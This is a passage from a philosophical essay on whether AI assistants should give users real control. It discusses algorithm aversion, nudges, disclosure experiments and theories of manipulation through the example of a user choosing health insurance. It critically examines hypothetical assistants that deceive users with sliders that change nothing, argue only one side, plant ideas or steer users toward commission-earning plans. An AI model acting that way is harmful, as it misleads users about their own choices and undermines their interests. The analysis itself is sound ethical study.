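Designers may not need to fake control if a little real control is enough to satisfy people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes. In their first experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use all of the model's forecasts or none. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth saw every forecast and could use it as much as they liked.

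People were considerably more likely to choose a forecasting model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to their choice. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts but did not necessarily want more.

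This supports the feeling view up to a point. If satisfaction hardly depends on how much control people have, a designer can remove most of that control with little loss of satisfaction. Tighter limits on adjustment even led to better forecasts in the long run. But all the adjustments were real, so the experiments don't show that controls that did nothing would serve people equally well. The task also had a correct answer, and people earned a bonus for getting close to it.

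An insurance company could also exploit this finding by deciding which plan Ruth gets and letting her choose the payment date, the deductible reminders and the colour of her card. Those choices would be real, and together they might make her feel that she controlled the whole arrangement.

### The experience machine

The value premise is the hardest to test by experiment, because it concerns what is worth having, not what people enjoy. Philosophers usually approach it through a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick describes a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You could believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He took this as a sign that we want to do certain things, not just experience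 doing them, which would mean that the feeling of choosing can't replace actually choosing.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard replied in 2010 that people may refuse to plug in because they prefer whatever life they already have. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would unplug. If people cared greatly about contact with reality, nearly all of them should want to leave. Only about half did when he told them nothing about what their real life was like, and a large majority preferred to stay when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

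De Brigard's result weakens the original intuition but doesn't show that reality has no value. A bias towards the familiar should have pushed his students to stay in the machine, yet about half wanted to leave, even though they would lose everyone they knew. That would be a strange choice if they cared only about their experiences. Curiosity may explain some of it, and students imagining the scenario may not know what they would really do.

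Unlike the novel in the tank, Ruth's insurance exists and will pay for a real operation. Her case is closer to Nozick's *result machine*, which would produce in the world any result that a person would have produced herself. Nozick objected that such machines would live our lives for us. That objection has some force for a marriage proposal or a letter to an estranged brother, where much of the value lies in who did it. It has much less force for choosing a deductible, and someone who hates paperwork might be glad to have a machine do it for her. So the value premise seems false for some decisions and nearly true for others.

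### Good results by whose standard?

The premise about results seems sound for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as forecasting test scores or avoiding errors in code. Ruth's choice is different because both plans are defensible. If she couldn't pay $520 a month without missing rent, Plan B would be the wrong plan for her even though it costs less over the year.

An assistant that reliably gives people good results in such cases has to respond to their priorities, choosing A for the woman who can't afford the premium and B for one who can. The outcome then depends on what people care about, so they keep a good deal of actual control even if the sliders are fake. If the assistant ignores their priorities, some people will get a result that is bad by their own standards. Either way, the case no longer shows that losing actual control is harmless.

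A defender could answer that an assistant might succeed without responding to anyone's priorities, because nearly all its users want the same thing. That is true where people agree, but the success would be a matter of luck, and the assistant would serve an unusual user badly.

### Stopping a mistaken assistant

Capable assistants still make mistakes, and a person with real control can sometimes stop them. Whether this improves results depends on how well she can tell bad proposals from good ones. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, 5 of which are wrong, and the user rejects half of the wrong ones. That leaves 2.5 mistakes. If she also rejects 1% of the 95 good proposals, and does worse as a result, that adds 0.95 mistakes, for a total of 3.45, which is still fewer than the 5 she would get by accepting everything. If she rejects 5% of the good ones, the total rises to 7.25, and she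 would have done better to accept everything.

As the assistant improves, a user needs better judgement for her veto to remain useful. If only one proposal in 100 is bad and she catches half of the bad ones, her veto does more harm than good once she wrongly rejects more than about one in 200 good proposals. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's adjustments to algorithmic forecasts often make the forecasts worse. So the argument from error correction is weaker than it first appears, and it may weaken further as assistants improve.

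But counting mistakes ignores how serious they are. Ruth loses little if she rejects a good plan for another reasonable one, but she benefits a great deal if she stops the assistant from enrolling her in a plan that doesn't cover her surgeon. Her knowledge of her own circumstances is most useful for catching this more serious kind of error, because the assistant may not know who her surgeon is. And when an assistant serves a million people, a fault can affect all of them at once. Users who can see and reject a bad result give the company a chance to discover the fault.

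A fake control removes this safeguard and hides that it is gone. Pacific Standard describes how early electronic telephone exchanges occasionally misdialled. The engineers let these calls go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had dialled wrongly, hung up and tried again. Callers lost a few seconds to this trick. But if Ruth sees a plan that looks wrong, she will probably conclude that she set the sliders badly and move them again.

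Feeling in control doesn't seem to make people better at stepping in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Participants' sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. Intentions are a weak guide to what drivers would do, but the result gives no reason to think that feeling in control can replace actual control.

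### Blame and false belief

Fake controls also change whom people blame. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often took responsibility when a feed didn't turn out as they expected, even if its settings worked at random. Imagine that the original slider assistant gives Ruth plan A and she then needs the operation. She owes $7,000, her sister reminds her that she picked the cheap plan, and Ruth blames only herself. The company can use the record of her slider settings as evidence that she chose the plan.

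Making the company pay for bad outcomes while leaving the sliders as they are would protect Ruth's savings. But it wouldn't correct her belief that she had judged badly, and an honest letter explaining why she was entitled to compensation would end the illusion. Good outcomes would also mislead her. If the knee heals without surgery, Ruth will think she is good at choosing insurance and may advise her sister to set the sliders the same way.

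Her false belief can therefore do harm even if she never discovers it. People use their beliefs about what they control to decide what to check, what to learn and when to ask for help. Ruth won't consult a broker about a decision she thinks she has already made carefully. Some philosophers would also say that being deceived about one's own life is bad in itself, but the case against the sliders doesn't depend on this.

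The feeling of control can also weaken when people learn how AI influences them. *Losing Control!* (Finze, Trapp and Haug, 2024) reports a pilot study that used scenarios to make people more aware of how AI can nudge them. This awareness lowered their sense of agency, which made them less willing to engage with AI. A company whose product relies on a false sense of control therefore has a commercial reason to keep its users from learning how the product works. Misleading users about their control is also risky for the company. Hsu and colleagues recall that Facebook offered a setting to share data with friends only but still passed the data to apps that those friends used. Facebook later paid a $5 billion settlement.

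Some placebo buttons are acceptable. A pedestrian who presses a dead button waits as long as she would have anyway, learns nothing harmful and blames nobody. There is no mistake to stop, and nothing later depends on her belief that the button works, so the feeling view is close to right for decisions like this, though not for choosing a health plan.

### Control that people don't feel

People who don't feel in control may not use the control they have, which is a difficulty for the control view's claim that only actual control matters. Pacific Standard mentions experiments with rehabilitation robots that tell a patient she is using less force than she actually is. The aim is to help her overcome a learned sense of weakness that keeps her from using the strength her arm already has.

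The same could happen with an assistant. As the experiments on arguing with AI suggested, people who assume its position is fixed may not bother to object, even if one sentence would have changed its answer. An assistant that would switch Ruth to plan B on request gives her real control only if it occurs to her to ask. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. Those who felt more able to shape its output perceived more control over the experience and reported greater gains in what they could do. Causation may run the other way, since people who are good at using AI have reason to feel in control of it. The study of drivers, where the sense of agency made no significant difference, is another reason for caution.

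Someone who holds the control view can accept much of this and say that the feeling of control matters only because it gets people to exercise actual control. This position is reasonable, but it would justify misleading people whenever that made them more assertive. The rehabilitation robot is an example, and many patients might not mind. A stranger example would be a chatbot that exaggerated its willingness to change its mind so that users would argue with it more.

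### Accurate feelings and open delegation

On the matching view, a person's feeling of control should match the control she actually has. By that standard, both the sliders and an assistant whose flexibility Ruth doesn't know about are flawed. The view also fits the arguments from error and blame, because a person who knows how little control she has can look for another safeguard and decline to take the blame.

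The standard has to apply to people's considered judgements, because designers can't adjust a fleeting feeling to match the facts. Researchers could ask users how much the outcome would have changed if their priorities had been different, and compare the answers with the measured figure. In the earlier worked example, user control was 0.38, so if users put it at 0.70 on average, they overestimate it by 0.32. With the original sliders, user control was zero, so any positive answer is an overestimate.

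If Finze and colleagues are right that awareness of AI's influence makes people feel less in control and less willing to use AI, telling them about that influence would lead some to give up tools that were helping them. But that loss is a poor argument for deception in a choice as important as Ruth's, because she can weigh the help against the influence only if she knows about both.

The standard doesn't say how much control people ought to have, so accuracy is best treated as one requirement among several.

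It does allow *open delegation*, in which a person knowingly gives up control of a decision, as when a tired Ruth tells the assistant to pick a plan for her. Some people in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues did much the same when they accepted all the model's forecasts, knowing they couldn't change any. It would be odd to say they had wronged themselves.

Delegation can still go wrong when someone is right about how much control they have given up but wrong about who has gained it. Suppose Ruth hands the choice of insurance plan to an assistant that favours plan A because the insurer pays a commission on it. She knows she didn't choose the plan, so her sense of control is accurate. But she thought the assistant would choose for her benefit. To know what she was agreeing to, she also needed to know about the commission.

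She also needs to be able to take the decision back. If she can tell the assistant in November to stop choosing for her, a bad plan lasts only a year. If the assistant renews the plan automatically and hides the setting, a choice she made one tired evening may determine her insurance for a decade. The same concern applied to unused power, where the key to the candy cabinet had to be available on request. Even with a visible setting, after several years she may no longer know enough about deductibles to want the decision back.

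## Nudges: does it help if influence is open and easy to resist?

Someone who lets an assistant choose for her needs a setting she can see and change. Defenders of nudging set a similar condition. They agree that the layout of a form or canteen influences people, but think this is acceptable as long as the influence is open and easy to refuse. The ticked box beside plan A seems to support their view, since Ruth can see the tick and move it with one click.

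The best-known defence of nudges comes from Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, break it into three steps. The first is that options always have to be arranged somehow and no arrangement is neutral, so opposing nudges as such is a "literal non-starter". The second is that a nudge leaves every option open, so anyone who dislikes where it points can choose differently. The third is that a government should use only nudges that it would be able and willing to defend to its citizens, a rule that Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls and call the *publicity principle*. Thaler and Sunstein add that nudges should serve people's interests as people judge them themselves.

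### Influence that no one can avoid

An assistant has to describe one plan first, but it could randomize the order. Suppose 53% of people choose plan A when they hear about it first and 47% when they hear about it second. If a million people use an assistant that always starts with A, about 530,000 of them will choose it. If the assistant tosses a coin for each user, about 500,000 will, and nobody will have decided which plan the order favors.

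Hansen and Jespersen make the same point with a deliberately absurd comparison. The fact that everyone dies doesn't justify killing anyone. Similarly, some influence may be unavoidable, but a person who aims it at a particular result is responsible for doing so. For this reason, they use "nudge" only for intentional influence.

Thaler and Sunstein have a reasonable reply. Once a canteen manager knows that food at eye level sells better, arranging the shelves at random is also a decision, and some customers will eat worse because of it. Most people would probably prefer a layout that helps them meet their own aims to one that is random or designed for profit. This is a good argument for putting fruit at eye level if most customers want to eat more of it. But it gives the company little reason to steer Ruth towards plan A, because both plans are defensible and the company doesn't know which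 one suits her.

Designers can also easily avoid using many nudges. Instead of ticking a box in advance, the company could leave both empty and wait for an answer, an approach known as *prompted choice*. Hansen and Jespersen discuss a version for organ donation, in which people applying for a driving licence must answer yes, no or undecided. Prompting takes time and will annoy some people, but it is always possible on a form with two plans. A company that ticks plan A therefore needs a reason for choosing A and can't say that it had to tick something.

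### Free to refuse

The second step depends on what it takes to be free to refuse. Thaler and Sunstein's definition restricts economic incentives but no others, so a violent electric shock would pass it, as Hansen and Jespersen note. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch proposed a stricter limit, under which a nudge also must not appreciably increase the time, trouble or social disapproval involved in choosing an alternative. An assistant that answers every refusal with another half-hour of questions would fail this test, even though plan B stays on the list.

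A person can lose nothing by refusing and still be unlikely to think of it. The philosopher Yashar Saghai tried to account for this in his definition of *resistibility*, meaning how easily a person can decline to go along with an influence. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, quote his three conditions. The person must be able to notice the pressure on her, she must be able to hold back the inclination it triggers, and nothing in her situation may seriously interfere with her using these two abilities, which should take relatively little effort.

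Ruth probably meets these conditions when the form has a ticked box, unless she is filling it in at midnight on the last day of enrolment. She may well fail the first condition when the assistant plants the idea, because its questions look like ordinary interest in her circumstances.

Hansen and Jespersen find an inconsistency in defending nudges by appeal to freedom of choice. The case for nudging begins with evidence that people often fail to act on their considered preferences because they forget, follow habits or respond to irrelevant features of a situation. A defender can't then assume that the same people, though free to resist a nudge, will notice it and resist whenever it steers them wrong.

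The earlier measure of control can show how valuable an open option is. If 60% of people who want wide cover still end up with plan A when its box is already ticked, being able to choose B has done little for most of them. But that figure doesn't prove that the tick was hard to resist. Most people could easily read the back of a cereal packet, but few do. De Marco and Douglas likewise doubt that a nudge's success rate is enough to show how easy it is to resist. An open option is valuable to someone who already knows she wants it, but it doesn't help much if she never thinks about it.

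### What a watchful person could find out

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks why Thaler and Sunstein accept nudges but reject subliminal images. He imagines a government that fights obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. If the government announces beforehand that it will use such images, viewers have what Bovens calls *type transparency*, because they know this kind of influence is in use. But they lack *token transparency*, because they can't recognise any particular instance when it happens. Thaler and Sunstein would still object to the images, so Bovens concludes they must want token transparency too.

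Bovens doesn't ask the canteen to put up a sign explaining why its shelves are arranged as they are, because he thinks nudges "work best in the dark". His evidence is informal. People often add an expensive radio when they buy a car, though they would never spend so much on the same radio the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens therefore settles for token transparency in principle, which requires only that a watchful person could identify the intention behind a nudge and alert others. This protects both the minority who never agreed to nudging and the voters who did, since a government with permission to show subliminal images of carrots could slip in advertisements for itself before an election.

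Bovens's test gives some odd results for the five assistants. The ticked box passes. The sliders arguably pass too, because Ruth could move each one from end to end, see plan A every time and work out that they do nothing. The sliders are still a deception, so passing the test can't be enough to make an influence acceptable. The idea-planting assistant does worse on the test than the sliders, because to detect its influence Ruth would have to notice the questions it didn't ask.

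Ordinary people may also find it harder to watch for nudges than Bovens supposes. De Marco and Douglas suspect that many people don't know how defaults and wording affect choices, and even those who do may be unable to tell whether a given default or wording was deliberate. Ruth would have this difficulty with the one-sided assistant, which may favor one side without anyone having intended it.

### Four kinds of nudge

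Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges by two features. A nudge is transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to work out both its aim and its method from experiencing it. It is reflective if it influences a deliberate choice, for instance by changing what the person pays attention to, and automatic if it changes behaviour without deliberation.

| | **Transparent** | **Hidden** |
|---|---|---|
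| **Reflective** | The words "look right" painted on a London street | A doctor words the risks of a treatment so that the patient is more likely to accept it |
| **Automatic** | Relaxing music played while passengers board a plane | A canteen removes its trays so that people waste less food |

Hansen and Jespersen have few objections to transparent reflective nudges, which prompt people to think and are easy to reject. Transparent automatic nudges are harder to avoid, because people understand them only after they have worked. In Philadelphia, road planners burned images that looked like speed bumps into half a mile of road, and the average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles an hour within a month. By the time drivers could recognise the trick, they had already braked. Hansen and Jespersen hold the planners responsible for any side effects, such as drivers learning to ignore real bumps, and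 want people to have an easy way to complain. For hidden automatic nudges, they ask for active disclosure and possibly consent, at least to the general type of nudge.

They call hidden reflective nudges the manipulation of choice, a label that depends on a disputed definition of manipulation. The one-sided assistant and the idea-planting one both belong in this category. Ruth thinks carefully in both cases, but the assistant has selected what she thinks about, so her careful thought is not evidence that she chose without being steered.

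The ticked box is harder to classify as transparent or hidden. Hansen and Jespersen consider a printer that defaults to double-sided pages transparent, since anyone who prints will notice the result. But they consider automatic organ donor registration hidden, because few people think about what a default does. Ruth can see the tick, but she might assume that all such forms come with the box already ticked.

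Nudges can also work on good reasoning. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that they work through rules of thumb, many of which are sensible. One such rule is to leave things as they are when you don't know enough to make an informed choice. If Ruth leaves the tick beside plan A for that reason, she has reasoned quite well. Parmer worries that a designer can count on her good sense and use it to steer her to the plan the designer wants.

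### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

Many writers argue that a nudge is acceptable only if people can easily resist it, that people can easily resist only what they can easily become aware of, and that they can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent. If they are right, only transparent nudges are acceptable.

De Marco and Douglas reject the claim that people must be aware of a nudge to resist it. In their example, a chief executive wants his staff to buy more of the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria, so he secretly has them placed at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years to keep an athletic body, looks for a healthier snack and buys that. He has no idea that the placement could affect anyone, and he couldn't easily have found out. Yet he seems to have resisted the nudge without difficulty.

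De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, a colleague on a diet, to answer the objection that Jacob didn't resist anything because the snacks never tempted him. The placement does tempt her, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on, also without suspecting a nudge. A stricter critic might say that real resistance requires an intention to defy the nudger. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistibility would then matter much less morally. If a canteen secretly puts salad at eye level and a customer happily buys her usual pudding, it is hard to believe that the nudge wronged her just because she couldn't have intended to defy the nudger.

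The argument shows that resistance doesn't always require awareness. However, Jacob and Liliana arrived at the cafeteria with a firm goal that conflicted with the nudge, and Ruth has no such goal. She doesn't yet know whether she wants plan B, so nothing prompts her to push back when an assistant favours A. People in her position may need to know about an influence before they have any reason to resist it. Many of the Greenfields analysts seem to have been in much the same position, with no view until the agent offered one.

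Transparency can make a nudge harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer that enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them it did so to increase their savings. Staff may take this as expert advice and become less likely to opt out. De Marco and Douglas regard such cases as only weak evidence, and think the effect of transparency on resistance has to be assessed separately for each nudge.

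### Other reasons for openness

De Marco and Douglas don't deny that there may be other reasons for transparency, and accountability is an obvious one. Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, discusses the political scientist Henry Farrell's objection that people protest against a bad law but either don't notice a bad nudge or sidestep it. Jacob's case shows how resistibility can make this problem worse. He avoids the snacks so easily that he never complains, and Giovanni's scheme continues to work on colleagues with less settled habits.

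The publicity principle is too weak to solve this problem. Thaler and Sunstein support it partly because a government that couldn't defend its policies in public would be treating citizens as tools. But the principle requires only that the nudger be willing and able to defend the nudge, not that anyone hear about it. The company behind Ruth's assistant might be willing to explain that it favours low premiums because most self-employed people choose them, but nobody may ever ask. Hausman and Welch want governments to tell people about their nudges, even if this makes the nudges less effective.

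The matching view gives another reason, since Ruth can't accurately judge how much the choice was her own unless she knows the assistant favours plan A.

### What happens when people are told

If Bovens were right that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, Ivanković writes, there would be a dilemma. A nudge that people know about would be useless, and one that they don't know about would escape democratic control. Researchers have tested Bovens's claim by telling some people about a nudge and comparing their choices with those of people who weren't told.

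In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments they would want if they were dying and couldn't speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average. The form came with answers already ticked, which favoured comfort over a longer life for half the participants and prolonging life for the rest. Some participants learned about these defaults before they began and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

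Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers on five specific treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Among those who had been warned, the difference was about 10 points. When people learned about the defaults afterwards and chose again on the blank form, the difference was still 11 points.

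Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still had an effect despite the warning. Taken at face value, the warning removed about two-fifths of that effect, which would be a useful gain in control. They say only that the warning may have weakened it. The warning also told people that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat the ticks as advice. The reduction might be smaller if a company disclosed a default it recommended.

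A more troubling result from the same study is that the defaults influenced choices about specific treatments without detectably changing people's overall goal. In every group, more than three-quarters said they preferred comfort to a longer life. Among the unwarned people whose form favoured prolonging life, 78% chose comfort as their goal, but only 30% of their answers on specific treatments favoured comfort. The default influenced the details that would put the goal into practice, much as the Greenfields agent influenced the choices that led up to a recommendation. Someone who checked only that her general priorities were correct would have missed this influence.

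Disclosure made less difference in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Bruns and four co-authors. In their laboratory experiment, a default of giving €8 of a €10 fee towards reducing carbon emissions raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both didn't significantly change this effect. In the more cautious working-paper version, Bruns and colleagues called the findings on disclosing the default's possible influence somewhat inconclusive.

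On average, disclosing a nudge barely changes its effect. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined 114 comparisons from 19 publications, with 20,988 participants in total, in *‘Fear of the Light’?* Disclosure strengthened nudges by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. But results varied a great deal between studies, so disclosure may have strengthened some nudges and weakened others. Defaults accounted for 103 of the 114 comparisons, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

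Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews the same field and finds serious problems with its methods. Researchers disclose different things in the name of transparency, almost always through a message that can itself influence people. In one study, the message had a larger effect than the default it described. Often the researcher is also the nudger, asking for a favour such as answering extra questions without pay, and participants who depend on researchers' approval may comply for that reason. The stakes are usually low. Surveys in which people say they prefer open policies often compare completely different policies, such as an information campaign and a default, so the preference may have little to do with openness.

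Researchers also rarely confirm that disclosure made people aware of the nudge. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had been told. In another pair of studies, about a third noticed an undisclosed default, and nearly 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. If noticing a default halved its effect on a person, disclosure with those rates of noticing would reduce an overall effect of 20 points to about 17, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

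Michaelsen concludes that nudges generally still work when people are told about them. This largely answers Ivanković's dilemma, at least for defaults, but it gives less reason to hope that openness will give people back control. If a default moves choices by 15 points whether or not people have read about it, disclosing it does not reduce its influence.

People who read the disclosure and still keep the default may agree with it, may not have understood the disclosure, or may be unable to resist the influence. The exceptions in Michaelsen's review suggest that agreement matters. When participants imagined buying an apartment, disclosure reduced their choices of luxury extras that a default promoted, but not of environmentally friendly ones. In another experiment, disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. These are only a few results, but they fit the idea that people use disclosure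 mainly to reject nudges they dislike. Researchers could test this by recording people's priorities first and checking whether disclosure helps those whose priorities conflict with the default.

Disclosure also seems to have little effect on felt control. Several studies in the review found that it did not change people's sense of autonomy or their satisfaction with the choice, though the pilot study of AI nudging described earlier found that awareness lowered the sense of agency. People sometimes thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it only after choosing.

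### Nudges that adapt to the person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term *hypernudge* for choice architecture that uses large amounts of data to adapt to each person and is continually adjusted based on their responses. A canteen shelf looks the same to everyone and doesn't change when a customer reaches past the fruit, whereas an assistant can respond to each of Ruth's objections.

Tailoring can help because a single default can suit most people and still harm others. Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, reports that defaults can reduce climate contributions by highly motivated people, compared with a recommendation. A system that knew who those people were could skip the default for them. Similarly, an assistant that had asked about Ruth's knee could tick the plan that fits her answer, but it could also use her answer to work out how best to sell her the other plan.

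The three-step defence is weaker when the arrangement can adapt. An assistant has to say something first, but it doesn't have to keep changing its approach until the user agrees. Judging whether each message is easy to resist also misses their combined effect. Suppose Ruth wants plan B and each argument for A has a 20% chance of changing her mind. She could resist any one of them fairly easily, but if the chance stayed the same each time, the probability that she still wanted B after five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, the chance might fall as she grew suspicious or rise as the assistant found better arguments.

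The company might be willing to defend its general policy in public, but it couldn't list every influence in advance, because the model composes its replies during the conversation. Bovens's watchful person would also find the influence harder to spot, because Ruth can inspect only her own conversation, while anyone in the canteen can look at the shelf and compare notes with other customers.

The eight-week experiment with covert political argument showed how easy it is to exaggerate the power of such systems. The studies in the two reviews mostly concern fixed defaults, so they can't show what disclosure does in a long conversation that adapts to the user. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments on biased autocomplete and the bank's chatbot, and openness didn't reduce the influence in either.

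A conversation allows one kind of openness that a shelf can't, because Ruth can ask the assistant whether it favours a plan, what the best case for B would be and which facts about her would change its advice. But she has to think of asking, and the assistant has to be able to answer accurately. If it favours a plan as a by-product of its training, it may have no reliable information about that tendency to give her.

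## What makes influence manipulative

Hansen and Jespersen call some hidden nudges the manipulation of choice, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Most place it between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. That isn't enough to define it, because some harmless kinds of influence lie there too. A woman who dresses up for a job interview neither reasons with the interviewers nor coerces them, and hardly anyone would say she manipulates them.

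How designers define manipulation affects what they let an assistant say. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and tells her to be ashamed of a meal she ordered. A designer who thinks manipulation is always hidden might keep the message, since the user can see that the assistant is shaming her, but one who thinks open pressure can be manipulative would probably remove it.

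### Four accounts

In an influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. The weaknesses may be biases that nearly everyone has or personal vulnerabilities, such as money worries. The argument starts from the observation that someone who learns a friend manipulated her feels played, because she didn't understand her own motives at the time. If she had known about the influence, she could have taken it into account, as people do with open advice and even with threats.

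A second account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, it changes what a person does without any input from her deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This would explain why manipulation seems the opposite of rational persuasion. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, the strict reading excludes most everyday examples, since people who give in to a guilt trip do think about what to do. A looser reading covers every non-rational influence, but that would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for a job interview manipulative. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for example, defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing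 or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation with lying. A liar tries to make someone believe what he himself thinks is false, and he has lied even if the belief turns out to be true. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards he thinks they should meet. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. She should most strongly desire to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and shouldn't make a fact seem more important than it is. Noggle's main argument is that the same technique can be manipulation in one case and good counsel in another. A campaigner who describes a famine vividly is manipulating people if he privately thinks the crisis is minor, but not if he wants them to give it the weight he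 thinks it deserves.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, proposes two conditions for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but changed the term to indifference because a manipulator can plan his methods with great care. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) supports the account with the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects this to win the election. Klenk thinks she is manipulating them, since she cares only about whether her tactics work. A critic could reply that voters who heard good arguments have nothing to complain about, whatever her motives.

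### Four hard cases

The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels her trip. Klenk uses the case against the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because Janice can see what Mike is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases usually involve someone who tried to hide a tactic and failed. That explanation is hard to believe here, since Mike could announce his plan in advance and Janice might still stay home.

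The guilt trip is also a difficult case for Noggle, because Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty and so, by his own standards, isn't leading her astray. In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader account on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as acting against one's own better judgement. This would cover Janice if she gave in while still thinking she should go. Klenk says his own account classes the guilt trip as manipulation, but this depends on Mike not caring whether he gives Janice a reason. Mike may well believe that her parents' fear is a good reason to cancel.

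Klenk also worries that the hidden-influence account makes victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, since it implies that a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she sees through it. But a burglar is to blame for a burglary even if the householder could have locked the door, and a salesman who fails to manipulate a customer has still tried to.

A hidden influence can also be harmless. Suppose Ruth keeps forgetting her knee exercises, so her sister leaves the exercise band beside the kettle without saying why. Susser and colleagues distinguish exploiting a weakness from helping to correct one, so they would probably not call this manipulation. On Noggle's account, the sister isn't manipulating Ruth, because she is drawing Ruth's attention to something she herself considers relevant. On Klenk's account, she isn't manipulating Ruth if she chose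 the band to remind her why the exercises matter, but she is if she would have used any trick that got them done. This seems harsh, though Klenk doesn't treat "manipulation" as a criticism in itself. He thinks parents manipulate young children, and suspects that this is often permissible.

On some accounts, even a true and sincere compliment can be manipulative, depending on the speaker's motive. Suppose a neighbour tells Ruth that she is the best organiser in the street, because he wants her to run the summer party. He believes it, she knows what he wants, and her skill is a reason for her to accept. This isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account or the strict version of the bypassing account. For Noggle, it is manipulative if the neighbour expects her pleasure at the compliment to influence her decision more than he thinks it should. For Klenk, it is manipulative if he would have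 said it even if it gave her no reason to accept.

The last case is an adviser who says nothing false but argues only one side. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who wants to persuade Bob of her pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against it, but she leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, because Anna offers sound arguments for a conclusion she believes but suppresses information that Bob would want to consider.

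An omission counts as rational manipulation only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. A salesperson or a lawyer in court is exempt when everyone knows the job is to present one side. People short of time may also focus on their most important points, but Breakey thinks this excuse fails in a long discussion. An assistant can rarely use this excuse, because it can write as much as Ruth is willing to read.

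Under the hidden-influence account, Anna manipulates Bob if she is exploiting his trust that he is getting the full picture. Under the strict bypassing account, she doesn't, because she persuades him with arguments. Noggle counts deliberately omitting information as manipulation, but only if the speaker considers the information relevant, and Anna thinks it would mislead Bob. She may not be manipulating him under Klenk's definition either. It depends on whether she cares about showing Bob the reasons for her conclusion, which she does, and doesn't mention the reasons against it. That looks like a serious gap, since one-sided advice from a trusted source had a large effect on the Greenfields analysts.

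### The five insurance assistants

The accounts also differ on which of the five assistants that led Ruth to plan A manipulated her. Suppose the company built the open adviser to inform its customers, and built the other four to move customers to plan A because it earns more from A, even though it knows that B suits some of them better. The table uses the strict reading of "bypasses reason".

| Assistant | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Bypasses reason | Aims at a faulty state of mind | Indifferent to giving reasons |
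|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open adviser | No | No | No | No |
| Ticked box | Arguable, since Ruth sees the tick but perhaps not its effect | Yes, if she never thinks about it | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided arguments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
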